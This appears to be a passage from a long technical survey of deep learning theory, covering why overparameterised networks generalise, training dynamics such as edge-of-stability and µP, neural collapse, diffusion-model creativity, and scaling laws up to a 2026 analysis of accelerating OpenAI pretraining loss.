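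With three input bits, for example, there are eight inputs. If a learner has seen the labels of six, the other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so its average accuracy on them is 50%.

Real tasks are not drawn evenly from all possible labellings. Twenty input bits allow $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ labellings, but circuits with 100 two-input gates can compute fewer than $2^{1{,}782}$ of them. If the target is known to be in this smaller group, a learner could search for a 100-gate circuit that fits the examples, and about 12,400 random examples would be enough to reach 90% accuracy on new inputs with 99% confidence.

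Compositional sparsity can therefore explain how a moderate amount of data could be enough. But no computer could search through $2^{1{,}782}$ circuits, and the smaller group includes every parity of the 20 bits, since each needs at most 19 gates. The tasks that deep networks learn well must have another property that suits gradient descent, which compositional sparsity doesn't identify.

### What the limits leave open about a trained network

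A limit on what one forward pass can compute sometimes supports a conclusion about a particular model. If the usual conjecture is right and a model succeeds on long sequences from $A_5$, He and colleagues' theorems imply that its success depends on the content of its chain of thought. The theorems don't require the chain to be readable or to describe the model's reasoning accurately.

The limits exclude very little on short inputs. There are only 216,000 sequences of three elements from $A_5$, so a model could have stored all the answers in its weights. When a task has one shallow algorithm, it usually has others. For example, one layer of 1,024 units can compute the parity of 1,024 bits by adding the zigzag's corners one at a time, and 20 units can compute it by folding the interval. Poggio notes that a function generally has more than one compositional structure, so even if we proved that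 a task is compositional, we would not know which structure a trained network uses.

The chess network from the first section has 15 layers, too few to examine thousands of positions one after another in a single pass. But 15 layers are enough both to recognise familiar patterns and to follow a few lines of play in parallel, so we cannot tell from the network's depth alone whether it looks ahead.

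## Why do networks that can memorise their data still generalise?

A large network can memorise its training examples even when their labels are meaningless, yet the same network trained on real labels does well on new examples. The guarantees of classical learning theory can't explain this, because they are useful only for learners that can't memorise. According to most newer explanations, networks generalise because training finds a simple function. Researchers disagree about what makes a function simple, and about why a simple function should be the right one.

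### The classical guarantee

A learner picks a classifier from some class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers, or all the functions that one network design can compute with different weights. The classical theory measures how well the class can match labels chosen by coin toss. For training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and random labels $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, the Rademacher complexity is

$$\hat{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \text{average over } \sigma \text{ of } \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

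It is close to 0 if no classifier in the class does much better than chance on random labels, and it is 1 if some classifier can always match all of them. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \hat{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where the true error is the error rate on new examples from the same source. Theorists call a guarantee that covers the whole class at once uniform convergence.

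The VC dimension limits how large $\hat{R}_n$ can be. Linear classifiers with 10 input variables have a VC dimension of 11, so with 50,000 examples $\hat{R}_n$ is at most about 0.064. At 95% confidence, the true error is then no more than about 8 percentage points above the training error. But if a class can match any labels, $\hat{R}_n = 1$ and the bound on the true error is called vacuous because it is above 100%.

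### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that standard image networks can memorise their training data and still generalise. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation (the usual measures against memorising, such as penalising large weights).

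| Dataset and network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The CIFAR-10 network has about 1.65 million weights and was trained on 50,000 images. When trained on random labels, it did no better on new images than guessing among ten categories. Memorising the random labels took only a small multiple of the normal training time, and the CIFAR-10 networks could also memorise images made of pure noise.

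The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, images and training algorithm, so no measure that depends on those alone can explain why only one network generalised. This rules out the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of the function class. It also rules out uniform stability, a worst-case limit on how much replacing one training example can change the result, because that limit doesn't depend on the actual labels.

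Explicit regularisation is not the main explanation either. It raised test accuracy to 89.05% on CIFAR-10 and 77.84% on ImageNet, but the networks also generalised without it. Even with two kinds of regularisation, the ImageNet network fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular function that training reaches.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input variables. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights are enough. The construction places the images along a line, then uses one rectified linear unit per image to change the slope of the network's output so that it matches the next label. We know what each unit in this network does, and none of them represents a property of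 the images.

Networks that memorise their training data still learn something about the inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that the main directions of variation in the weights align with those in the data, which explains why training on random labels can help with a later task. This result concerns the weights as a whole, so it does not identify what any one unit detects.

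### Kernel machines memorise too

In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) found the same behaviour in kernel machines. On handwritten digits, a Gaussian kernel machine that fitted every training label exactly had a test error of 1.24%.

They then replaced 10% of the labels at random, in both the training and test sets. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured error of about 9%, since one random label in ten is correct by chance. A kernel machine that fitted all 15,000 noisy training labels had an error of 11.41%. The same kind of machine trained on clean labels had an error of 2.39%, which would have been 11.15% on the noisy test labels. Memorising about 1,350 wrong labels therefore raised the error by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

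Memorising can do more harm in other models. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, also fits every training label, but its error on the noisy data was 21.21%.

How easily a model memorises data doesn't explain how well it generalises. A kernel machine with a Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak, needed 7 passes through the digits to fit random labels and 4 to fit the real ones. A machine with a Gaussian kernel needed 873 passes for the random labels and 20 for the real ones, but the two kernels had similar test errors.

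Belkin and colleagues also proved that, when labels are noisy, the length $\|f\|$ of a Gaussian kernel machine that fits them must grow almost exponentially with the number of examples. Most bounds for kernel machines increase with that length, so they get worse as data accumulates. The eigenvalue formula from the section on kernel machines avoids this problem because it predicts the average error instead of bounding the worst-case error.

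### Why a smaller class may not rescue the bound

An obvious way to repair the classical bound is to apply it only to the functions that training reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first tested existing bounds of this kind on five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. As the number of examples $m$ grew, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, while the bounds rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. The bounds depend on the size of the weights or their distance from their initial values, and both increased with more data. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

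They then constructed a linear classifier for which even the best possible repair fails. Each input has a few variables that carry the label and very many that carry only noise. With 1,000 examples and about a million noise variables, scaled as in their construction, the useful variables contribute 4 to the score in the correct direction after one step of gradient descent. On a new input, the noise variables contribute a random amount of typical size 1, so the classifier is almost always right.

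On a training example, the noise variables contribute about 32 in the correct direction, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. If the noise in every training example is reversed and the rest is unchanged, the score becomes $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. The reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. Uniform convergence requires the classifier's error on nearly all likely datasets, including this one, to be close to its true error, so any such bound must allow for an error near 100%.

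In this example, about 89% of the weight vector's squared length comes from memorised noise. Someone studying the weights would mostly find traces of the training set, even though the classifier works because of the remaining 11%.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. They suspect that deep networks learn a simple boundary with many tiny distortions near the training examples. Their proof covers two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the true error. It doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation.

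A uniform convergence guarantee can still work if it covers only predictors that fit their training data perfectly. This restriction excludes the pairing of a classifier with its reversed dataset, because the classifier doesn't fit that dataset. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) uses such a guarantee to prove that, for some linear regression problems, the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm approaches the best possible error as the amount of training data grows.

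### Double descent with 100 examples

Statisticians traditionally expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as a model gained parameters, falling while the model captured real patterns and rising once it fitted noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) showed that the error can fall again after the model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, a pattern called double descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the pattern back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with linear regression.

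In Wilson's example, the input variables are noisy copies of the answer. Suppose the answer $s$ varies with variance 1, and each of $p$ input variables equals $s$ plus its own noise, also of variance 1. We fit 100 examples by least squares and, if many weight vectors fit perfectly, choose the shortest. With fewer than 99 variables, the expected squared error on a new example is

$$E = \frac{1}{p+1} \cdot \frac{99}{99 - p}$$

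The first factor is the error of the best possible rule, which falls as there are more copies to average. The second is the error added by estimating $p$ weights from only 100 examples. Beyond 100 variables, the eigenvalue formula for kernel machines gives a close approximation.

| Input variables | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.101 |
| 49 | 0.040 |
| 90 | 0.121 |
| 98 | 1.000 |
| 200 | about 0.010 |
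| 1,000 | about 0.0012 |

With 98 variables, the model does no better than always guessing 0. Fitting the examples usually takes large weights of opposite signs, which cancel on the training data but not on new inputs. With 1,000 variables, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. The one with the shortest weight vector uses all the variables, with weights of about 0.001 each, so deleting any one variable would barely change the predictions.

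Some of the improvement comes from the information in the additional variables, so the example doesn't prove that adding parameters helps by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also stresses that larger models do not always generalise better, because the curve depends on the noise, the features, the optimiser and any regularisation.

### Where the memorised noise goes

The labels in Wilson's example have no errors of their own. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a linear model can fit labels that do contain errors and still predict well. Suppose the inputs vary strongly in 5 directions, and very slightly and equally in $N$ others. If the noise in the labels has variance $\sigma^2$, then up to constant factors it adds

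$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{5}{n} + \frac{n}{N}\right)$$

to the error of the shortest perfect fit. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating five weights, and the second is the cost of memorising noise. With $n = 100$ examples and $N = 100{,}000$ weak directions, the terms are 0.05 and 0.001. With only 1,000 weak directions, the second term rises to 0.1.

In the first case, memorising does little harm to predictions on new inputs because each training input has its own random pattern across the weak directions. The model can store the error in that input's label along this pattern, which hardly overlaps with new inputs. The review *Deep learning* (2021) describes the resulting predictor as the sum of a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise.

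This depends on the data. The weak directions must also have little total variance compared with the number of examples, or the model fails to learn the strong ones. If the input distribution is fixed and infinite-dimensional, overfitting is benign only for a narrow range of eigenvalue patterns, such as those that fall slightly faster than $1/k$.

The theory is much less complete for networks. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) says that understanding when overfitting is harmful, beyond least squares, is a big unsolved challenge, and that practical cases often fall between benign and harmful. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says there is still no complete theory of double descent outside solvable models such as linear regression and kernel machines.

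### Does training prefer simple functions?

In linear regression, we can prove which perfect fit gradient descent reaches. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weight vector, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of those inputs. Only one weight vector of this form fits all the labels, and it is the shortest that does, for the same reason that the representer theorem holds. This preference for short solutions is called an implicit bias because nothing in the training loss rewards them.

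The length of the weight vector is a poor general measure of simplicity, however. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a linear method and got a test error of 1.2% with a weight vector of length about 220. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the length rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. We can use length to single out one solution for a given set of input variables, but not to choose the variables.

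Deep networks have no equivalent of the representer theorem to identify the function that training tends to find. Even the number of parameters is an unreliable measure of capacity. The functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter, $\alpha$, but suitable choices of it can produce any pattern of signs on arbitrarily large sets of points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

### Bounds from compression

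A different kind of bound gives each classifier its own allowance. Before seeing the data, we assign every possible classifier $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The proof assigns each classifier $h$ a share $\delta P(h)$ of the permitted failure probability, so the total is at most $\delta$. If we give more weight to classifiers with shorter descriptions, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly $C \ln 2$ for a classifier that takes $C$ bits to store, regardless of the size of the whole class.

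Storing all 1.65 million weights of the CIFAR-10 network at 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits, which makes the square root about 19, too large to be useful. With 50,000 examples, the square root falls to 0.1 only if we can describe the trained network, given its architecture, in about 1,440 bits (180 bytes). This is impossible for random labels, because a network that reproduces 50,000 random choices among ten categories almost always takes at least 166,000 bits to describe, which puts the square root above 1. Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound can therefore distinguish real labels from random ones.

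PAC-Bayes bounds reduce the complexity term further by replacing a single set of weights with a distribution $Q$ over many sets, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the divergence between $Q$ and the prior. If many nearby settings work equally well, we don't have to specify the weights precisely. Wilson cites one such bound, which limits the error of a CIFAR-10 model with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

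Researchers have extended these methods to language models. Wilson reports non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters, and recent versions become tighter as models grow. Suppose a model with a billion 16-bit weights learns from 10 billion tokens, which we treat as independent. For the simple formula to guarantee that the model's error rate in predicting the next token is within 10 percentage points of its training error, we would have to compress the model from 2 gigabytes to about 36 megabytes. The published bounds need extra steps because tokens in real text depend on one another.

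We can measure how simple a real network is by the size of its compressed file. This size is only an upper limit on the length of the network's shortest possible description, which is not computable. The generalisation guarantee applies to the network that the file reproduces, which may differ from the original. Nagarajan and Kolter object that a good bound for a compressed or modified network may not explain why the original generalises.

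The bound doesn't help explain individual units either. It depends only on the length of the file, and a short file need not contain a separate entry for any unit or for anything a unit detects.

### Counting the weights that hardly matter

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures complexity by how many settings of the weights work almost equally well. For example, a linear unit with input weight $a$ and output weight $b$ contributes $abx$ to the output when its input is $x$. If the correct contribution is zero, the extra loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$, so it vanishes whenever either weight is zero. For random weights between $-1$ and $1$, the chance that $a^2b^2$ is below 0.0001 is 5.6%. For a loss of $a^2 + b^2$, which has a single best setting, the chance is 0.008%.

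The share of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$. The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, is half the number of parameters in an ordinary statistical model, but it can be much smaller than that in a network. For a Bayesian learner, which averages over weight settings according to how well they explain the data, the expected extra error after $n$ examples is about $\lambda/n$. The coefficient depends on the data, so the same network can be simpler on one task than on another.

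Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, so applying the result to ordinary training requires a further assumption. Wilson cites some evidence that volume matters whatever the algorithm. In one experiment, researchers drew random weights until a network fit its training data, and the networks they found generalised about as well as trained ones. This suggests that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well can greatly outnumber those that don't, at least where random guessing is feasible.

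The learning coefficient is a single number for the whole network around a given solution. In the two-weight example, it reflects the unit's redundancy, but it is the same whether training sets $a$ or $b$ to zero.

### Is there still a mystery?

Wilson argues that none of these phenomena is special to deep learning or requires a new theory of generalisation. A degree-150 polynomial can fit pure noise, but it will fit simple data with a simple curve if the coefficients of higher powers of $x$ are penalised more. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, which favours some solutions while still letting the model represent almost anything. A Gaussian process, a probabilistic relative of the kernel machine, also reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiments with partly random labels.

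Together with Belkin and colleagues' results, this makes a strong case that benign overfitting does not require depth. It is less clear that simplicity explains why the predictions are right. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that a theorem in classical theory connects generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, while the new accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual functions. They know of no comparable theorem for individual functions, and a function's description can be short in one language and long in another.

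They consider compression bounds a possible exception, but note that these are tight only if functions favoured by the chosen prior can fit the data. For a network that has already been trained and compressed, the bound doesn't need to assume that the world is simple, so Wilson is right that it can certify good generalisation. But explaining why such a short description exists does require that assumption. Wilson's explanation is that both neural networks and real-world data tend toward low complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be how people collect and organise datasets, which could make simple patterns easier to find.

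Wilson regards feature learning as relatively distinctive of neural networks. For example, a network trained to estimate the angle of a face can predict angles far from those in its training set, where comparing pixels would fail. Some kernel machines, such as recursive feature machines, can also learn features, but Wilson says it is not entirely clear why neural networks do it so efficiently.

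## What about training can theory predict?

Theory can predict the order in which simple networks learn the parts of a task, how sharply curved the loss becomes during training, how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider, and how a classifier arranges its final activations. These predictions concern whole networks or layers. For one family of image generators, a theory also predicts individual outputs, pixel by pixel.

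### When a deep linear network learns each part of a task

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the nonlinearity. With two layers, it computes $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. It can represent only functions that a single linear layer can, but its training dynamics are nonlinear because the output depends on products of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved these dynamics exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*.

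Suppose that the input variables are uncorrelated and vary equally. The correlations between inputs and outputs then define the task, and a singular value decomposition splits them into independent modes. Each mode pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs and has a strength $s$. If the initial weights line up with these patterns, every mode trains separately, with one weight $a$ in the first layer and one weight $b$ in the second:

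$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 (s - ab)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, and their product $u = ab$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. This is a logistic curve. It barely rises at first, because a small $u$ also makes the growth rate small, then climbs quickly and levels off at $s$. It gets halfway at

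$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)$$

When the starting weights are very small, a mode four times as strong is learned about four times sooner. If $u_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 4 gets halfway at time 1.04 and a mode of strength 1 at time 3.45, about 3.3 times later. The ratio of these times rises to 3.6 when $u_0$ is one millionth, and it approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink further.

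The order in which the modes are learned comes from depth. A single linear layer trained on the same inputs obeys $du/dt = s - u$, so every mode reaches half its final value at the same time, whatever its strength.

Suppose a network must learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Eight properties separate the animals from the plants, and one separates the canary from the salmon. If we score each property as $+1$ or $-1$, with 0 where it doesn't apply, the strengths of the two modes are in the ratio $2\sqrt8 : \sqrt2$, or 4 to 1. The network learns to tell animals from plants long before it can tell a canary from a salmon. The review *Neural networks* (2023) notes that psychologists have long used nonlinear networks to model how infants acquire such categories.

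Saxe and colleagues also pointed to simulations of nonlinear networks, which show similar long plateaus followed by rapid improvement. The exact formula does not apply to those networks, but they still tend to learn some components of a task before others. According to Simon and colleagues, smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen this tendency.

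The solution does not assign the modes to units. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2R^{-1})(RW_1)$$

so we can mix the hidden units together without changing what the network computes. A mode is a direction in the space of hidden activations, and it may involve every unit. We can predict when the network will separate animals from plants without knowing which units will do it.

The same equations do contain one exact law about individual units. The difference $a^2 - b^2$ never changes, because both squares grow at the same rate. A similar law holds for every rectified linear unit. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same, so the gradient has no component in the direction of this rescaling. If training steps are infinitely small, the squared length of the incoming weights and bias, minus that of the outgoing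 weights, therefore stays constant. Real training deviates slightly from the law, in ways theorists can predict. But the law constrains only the sizes of a unit's weights, and what the unit detects depends on their direction.

### Why gradient descent stays at the edge of stability

With finite steps, a learning rate can be too large. Take a loss with one weight and constant curvature, $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\lambda x^2$. Each step of gradient descent gives

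$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\lambda x_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x_t$$

The weight approaches zero only if $1 - \eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires

$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

If $\eta = 0.1$, the threshold is 20. With a curvature of 19, each step multiplies $x$ by $-0.9$, which leaves 0.5% of the starting distance after 50 steps. With a curvature of 21, the factor is $-1.1$, and the distance grows 117-fold over the same number of steps.

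A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and theorists call the largest one the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the earlier sections, using the whole training set for every step. At each learning rate they tried, the sharpness rose to $2/\eta$, then hovered at or just above that value while the loss kept falling. We might instead have expected successful training to keep the sharpness well below $2/\eta$.

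A model with two variables shows how training can survive there. Let the sharpness $S$ be a weight that training can change, and suppose that a constant force $c$ pushes it upward:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, S) = \tfrac12 S x^2 - cS$$

Gradient descent then gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta S_t)\,x_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t + \eta\left(c - \tfrac12 x_t^2\right)$$

While $x$ is small, $S$ grows steadily. Once $S$ passes $2/\eta$, $x$ oscillates with growing amplitude, and when $\tfrac12x^2$ exceeds $c$ the oscillations reduce $S$. The two effects balance when $S = 2/\eta$ and $x^2 = 2c$, where $x$ changes sign at every step and $S$ stays constant.

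Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that real networks have this kind of feedback. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues used it to describe the whole path of the weights as a smooth, time-averaged path plus oscillations in the unstable directions. In the example above, the smooth path would hold $S$ at $2/\eta$ and include the average effect of the swings without following each one. Simon and colleagues, including Cohen, report that the predicted paths closely match experiments. Computing such a path requires derivatives of the network's actual loss all along it, so the method explains a training run without providing a quicker way to find its result.

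Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks, though theorists have proved that it does in deep linear ones. In the two-weight example from the previous subsection, the sharpness goes from about $s$ at the start of training to $2s$ at the end, with a dip in between. The $2/\eta$ plateau is also specific to training on the full dataset. Most practical training uses small random batches, and experiments have found that smaller batches and larger learning rates both lead to flatter regions of the loss.

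### How to choose settings for a network too large to tune

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training rather than one the network learns. Developers can try dozens of learning rates on a small network but can't afford to on a very large one. The best value for the small network is usually wrong for the large one, and a short calculation shows why.

Consider a hidden unit that adds up $n$ inputs, each about 1 in size. Its random initial weights are typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, so the terms partly cancel and the sum is also about 1. The changes that training makes do not cancel in the same way. Adam, the widely used optimiser, moves each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step, and for a typical training input most of those changes push the sum in the same direction. One step can therefore change the sum by about

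$$n \times \eta$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, this is 1 for a layer of 1,000 units and 10 for a layer of 10,000, which would be much larger than the original sum. Making the learning rate for these weights proportional to $1/n$ prevents this growth.

The maximal update parameterisation (µP), which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021, gives such a rule for every layer. It makes each layer's activations change as much as possible without growing out of control as the network widens. It also scales down the network's output, which keeps even an infinitely wide network in the feature-learning regime. Because the network approaches a definite limit as it widens, a learning rate that suits a narrow version should also suit a wide one.

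Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run.

Theory also covers the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, while halving the number of steps, leaves the path of ordinary gradient descent nearly the same. For optimisers such as Adam, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. A simple model by McCandlish and colleagues describes the cost of finishing sooner. If $T$ is the number of steps, $E$ is the number of examples processed, and $T_{\min}$ and $E_{\min}$ are the smallest values that reach a given loss,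 then

$$\left(\frac{T}{T_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

Training a network in twice the minimum number of steps requires processing twice the minimum number of examples, and training it in 10% more than the minimum number of steps requires 11 times the minimum number of examples.

The infinite-width theory behind µP can make predictions because it follows the distribution of weights across a layer's units rather than tracking each unit. The learning-rate calculation above likewise required the number of units and the typical size of their inputs, but not what any unit responds to.

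### Where a classifier's activations end up

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues found that when an image classifier continues training after it has fitted its examples, the activations in its last hidden layer tend toward a simple arrangement, which they called neural collapse. All the training images in a category produce nearly the same vector, and the average vectors of the categories form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle.

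This arrangement spreads the categories as far apart as possible. Measure each category's average from the overall average and scale it to length 1, which gives vectors $m_1, \dots, m_C$. The squared length of their sum can't be negative, so if every pair meets at the same angle $\phi$,

$$\Big\|\sum_c m_c\Big\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\cos\phi \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \cos\phi \ge -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

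The regular simplex reaches this limit. The angle is 120 degrees with three categories and about 96 degrees with ten. Theorists have since shown that, in a simplified model where training can set the last layer's activations to any values, this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss plus a small penalty on large weights.

If the collapse is complete, the last layer's average vector for cats is as far from the one for dogs as from the one for trucks. These averages then don't reflect the greater visual similarity between cats and dogs, at least for the training images. Earlier layers separate the categories more gradually, often by a regular amount per layer. Similarly, each layer of a large language model reduces a measure of the error in predicting the next token by roughly the same factor.

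The theory predicts the distances and angles between the categories, but not how the simplex is oriented relative to the units. Ten categories need only nine dimensions, while the last hidden layer may have hundreds of units. The simplex would have the same shape whether one unit responded mainly to cats or every unit responded a little to all ten categories.

### A theory that predicts individual images

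During training, a diffusion model learns to estimate original images from noisy copies. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

If the training images are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate with the smallest squared error on noisy training images is a weighted average of the originals:

$$\hat x(x) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

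As the noise falls toward zero, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image. A model that learned its task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training set. Real diffusion models produce new images, so something must prevent them from learning the task perfectly.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced the failure to two restrictions in convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on the image patch around it, and the network applies the same rule at every position. The best estimate under these restrictions has almost the same formula, but it compares patches instead of whole images. For each pixel, it averages the centre pixels of training patches from every image and position, giving the most weight to those that most resemble the patch around that pixel.

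Neighbouring pixels can then follow patches from different training images, producing a mosaic that no training image contains. Because the restricted rule never compares distant parts of a picture, it can also produce a shirt with three sleeves.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the resulting images. They first calibrated one quantity, the patch size at each noise level. For their best-matching networks, the median $r^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four image datasets, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than predicting the average pixel value. For networks that also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another, the median on CIFAR-10 was only about 0.77.

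This is a much stronger result than predicting an average error, because the formula predicts the specific image that a given network will generate. The formula contains no hidden units. Its weights come from a Gaussian kernel applied to patches, so it resembles the kernel machines of the earlier sections, and we can trace any pixel back to the training patches that shaped it. Someone could use it to predict the network's output accurately without knowing what any of the network's units respond to.

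### Why scaling laws are still empirical

Larger language models predict text better, and they do so with surprising regularity. The loss here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that when data and computing power are not the limiting factor, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ approximately as

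$$L(N) \propto N^{-0.076}$$

Loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and multiplying it by ten cuts the loss by about 16%. Similar power laws hold for the amount of data and computing. Developers use them to decide how large a model to train before spending the money.

Nobody can yet derive the exponent of 0.076 from a description of the text and the network. There are several candidate explanations. In one, language consists of many separate patterns, and the $k$-th most common contributes an amount proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ to the loss. If a model with $N$ parameters learns roughly the $N$ most common patterns, the remaining loss is

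$$\sum_{k > N} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

In another explanation, the data are points on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface. A network with $N$ parameters can divide the surface into about $N$ pieces, each about $N^{-1/d}$ across. If it fits a linear function on each piece, its error is proportional to the square of that width, so its squared error falls as $N^{-4/d}$. An exponent of 0.076 would imply a surface of about 53 dimensions.

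Both calculations give a power law, so observing one doesn't show which calculation is correct. Each also explains the exponent only in terms of another quantity that is hard to measure independently, either the frequencies of the patterns or the dimension of the data. Simon and colleagues add that the exponent may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser, and that no framework can reliably predict it across realistic settings, though recent work has made some progress.

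The pattern explanation also suggests why someone can forecast the loss accurately but fail to predict abilities. If a network learns each pattern abruptly, as a deep linear network learns its modes, the total loss over thousands of patterns can still fall smoothly. A forecaster could then predict the total without knowing which pattern the network will learn next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives examples in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those values.

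### What happened to the trend in 2026

A scaling law describes one way of building models. To see what it implies for progress over time, suppose that the loss has a floor $L_\infty$ and falls toward it as computing power $Q$ grows:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,Q^{-\alpha}$$

If $Q$ grows by the same factor every year and the methods stay the same, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each year.

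OpenAI's figures showed the opposite. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, analyses data on 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Estimates of the acceleration range from four to ten times depending on how the lines are fitted, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

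The graph plots loss against release date, not computing power, so the change does not refute the scaling laws. But it does show how little such a law can forecast when developers change their methods or spending. Either $Q$ began to grow much faster or the constants changed, and the law predicts neither. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the work. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a similar explanation as the default, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research and unused computing power all at once.

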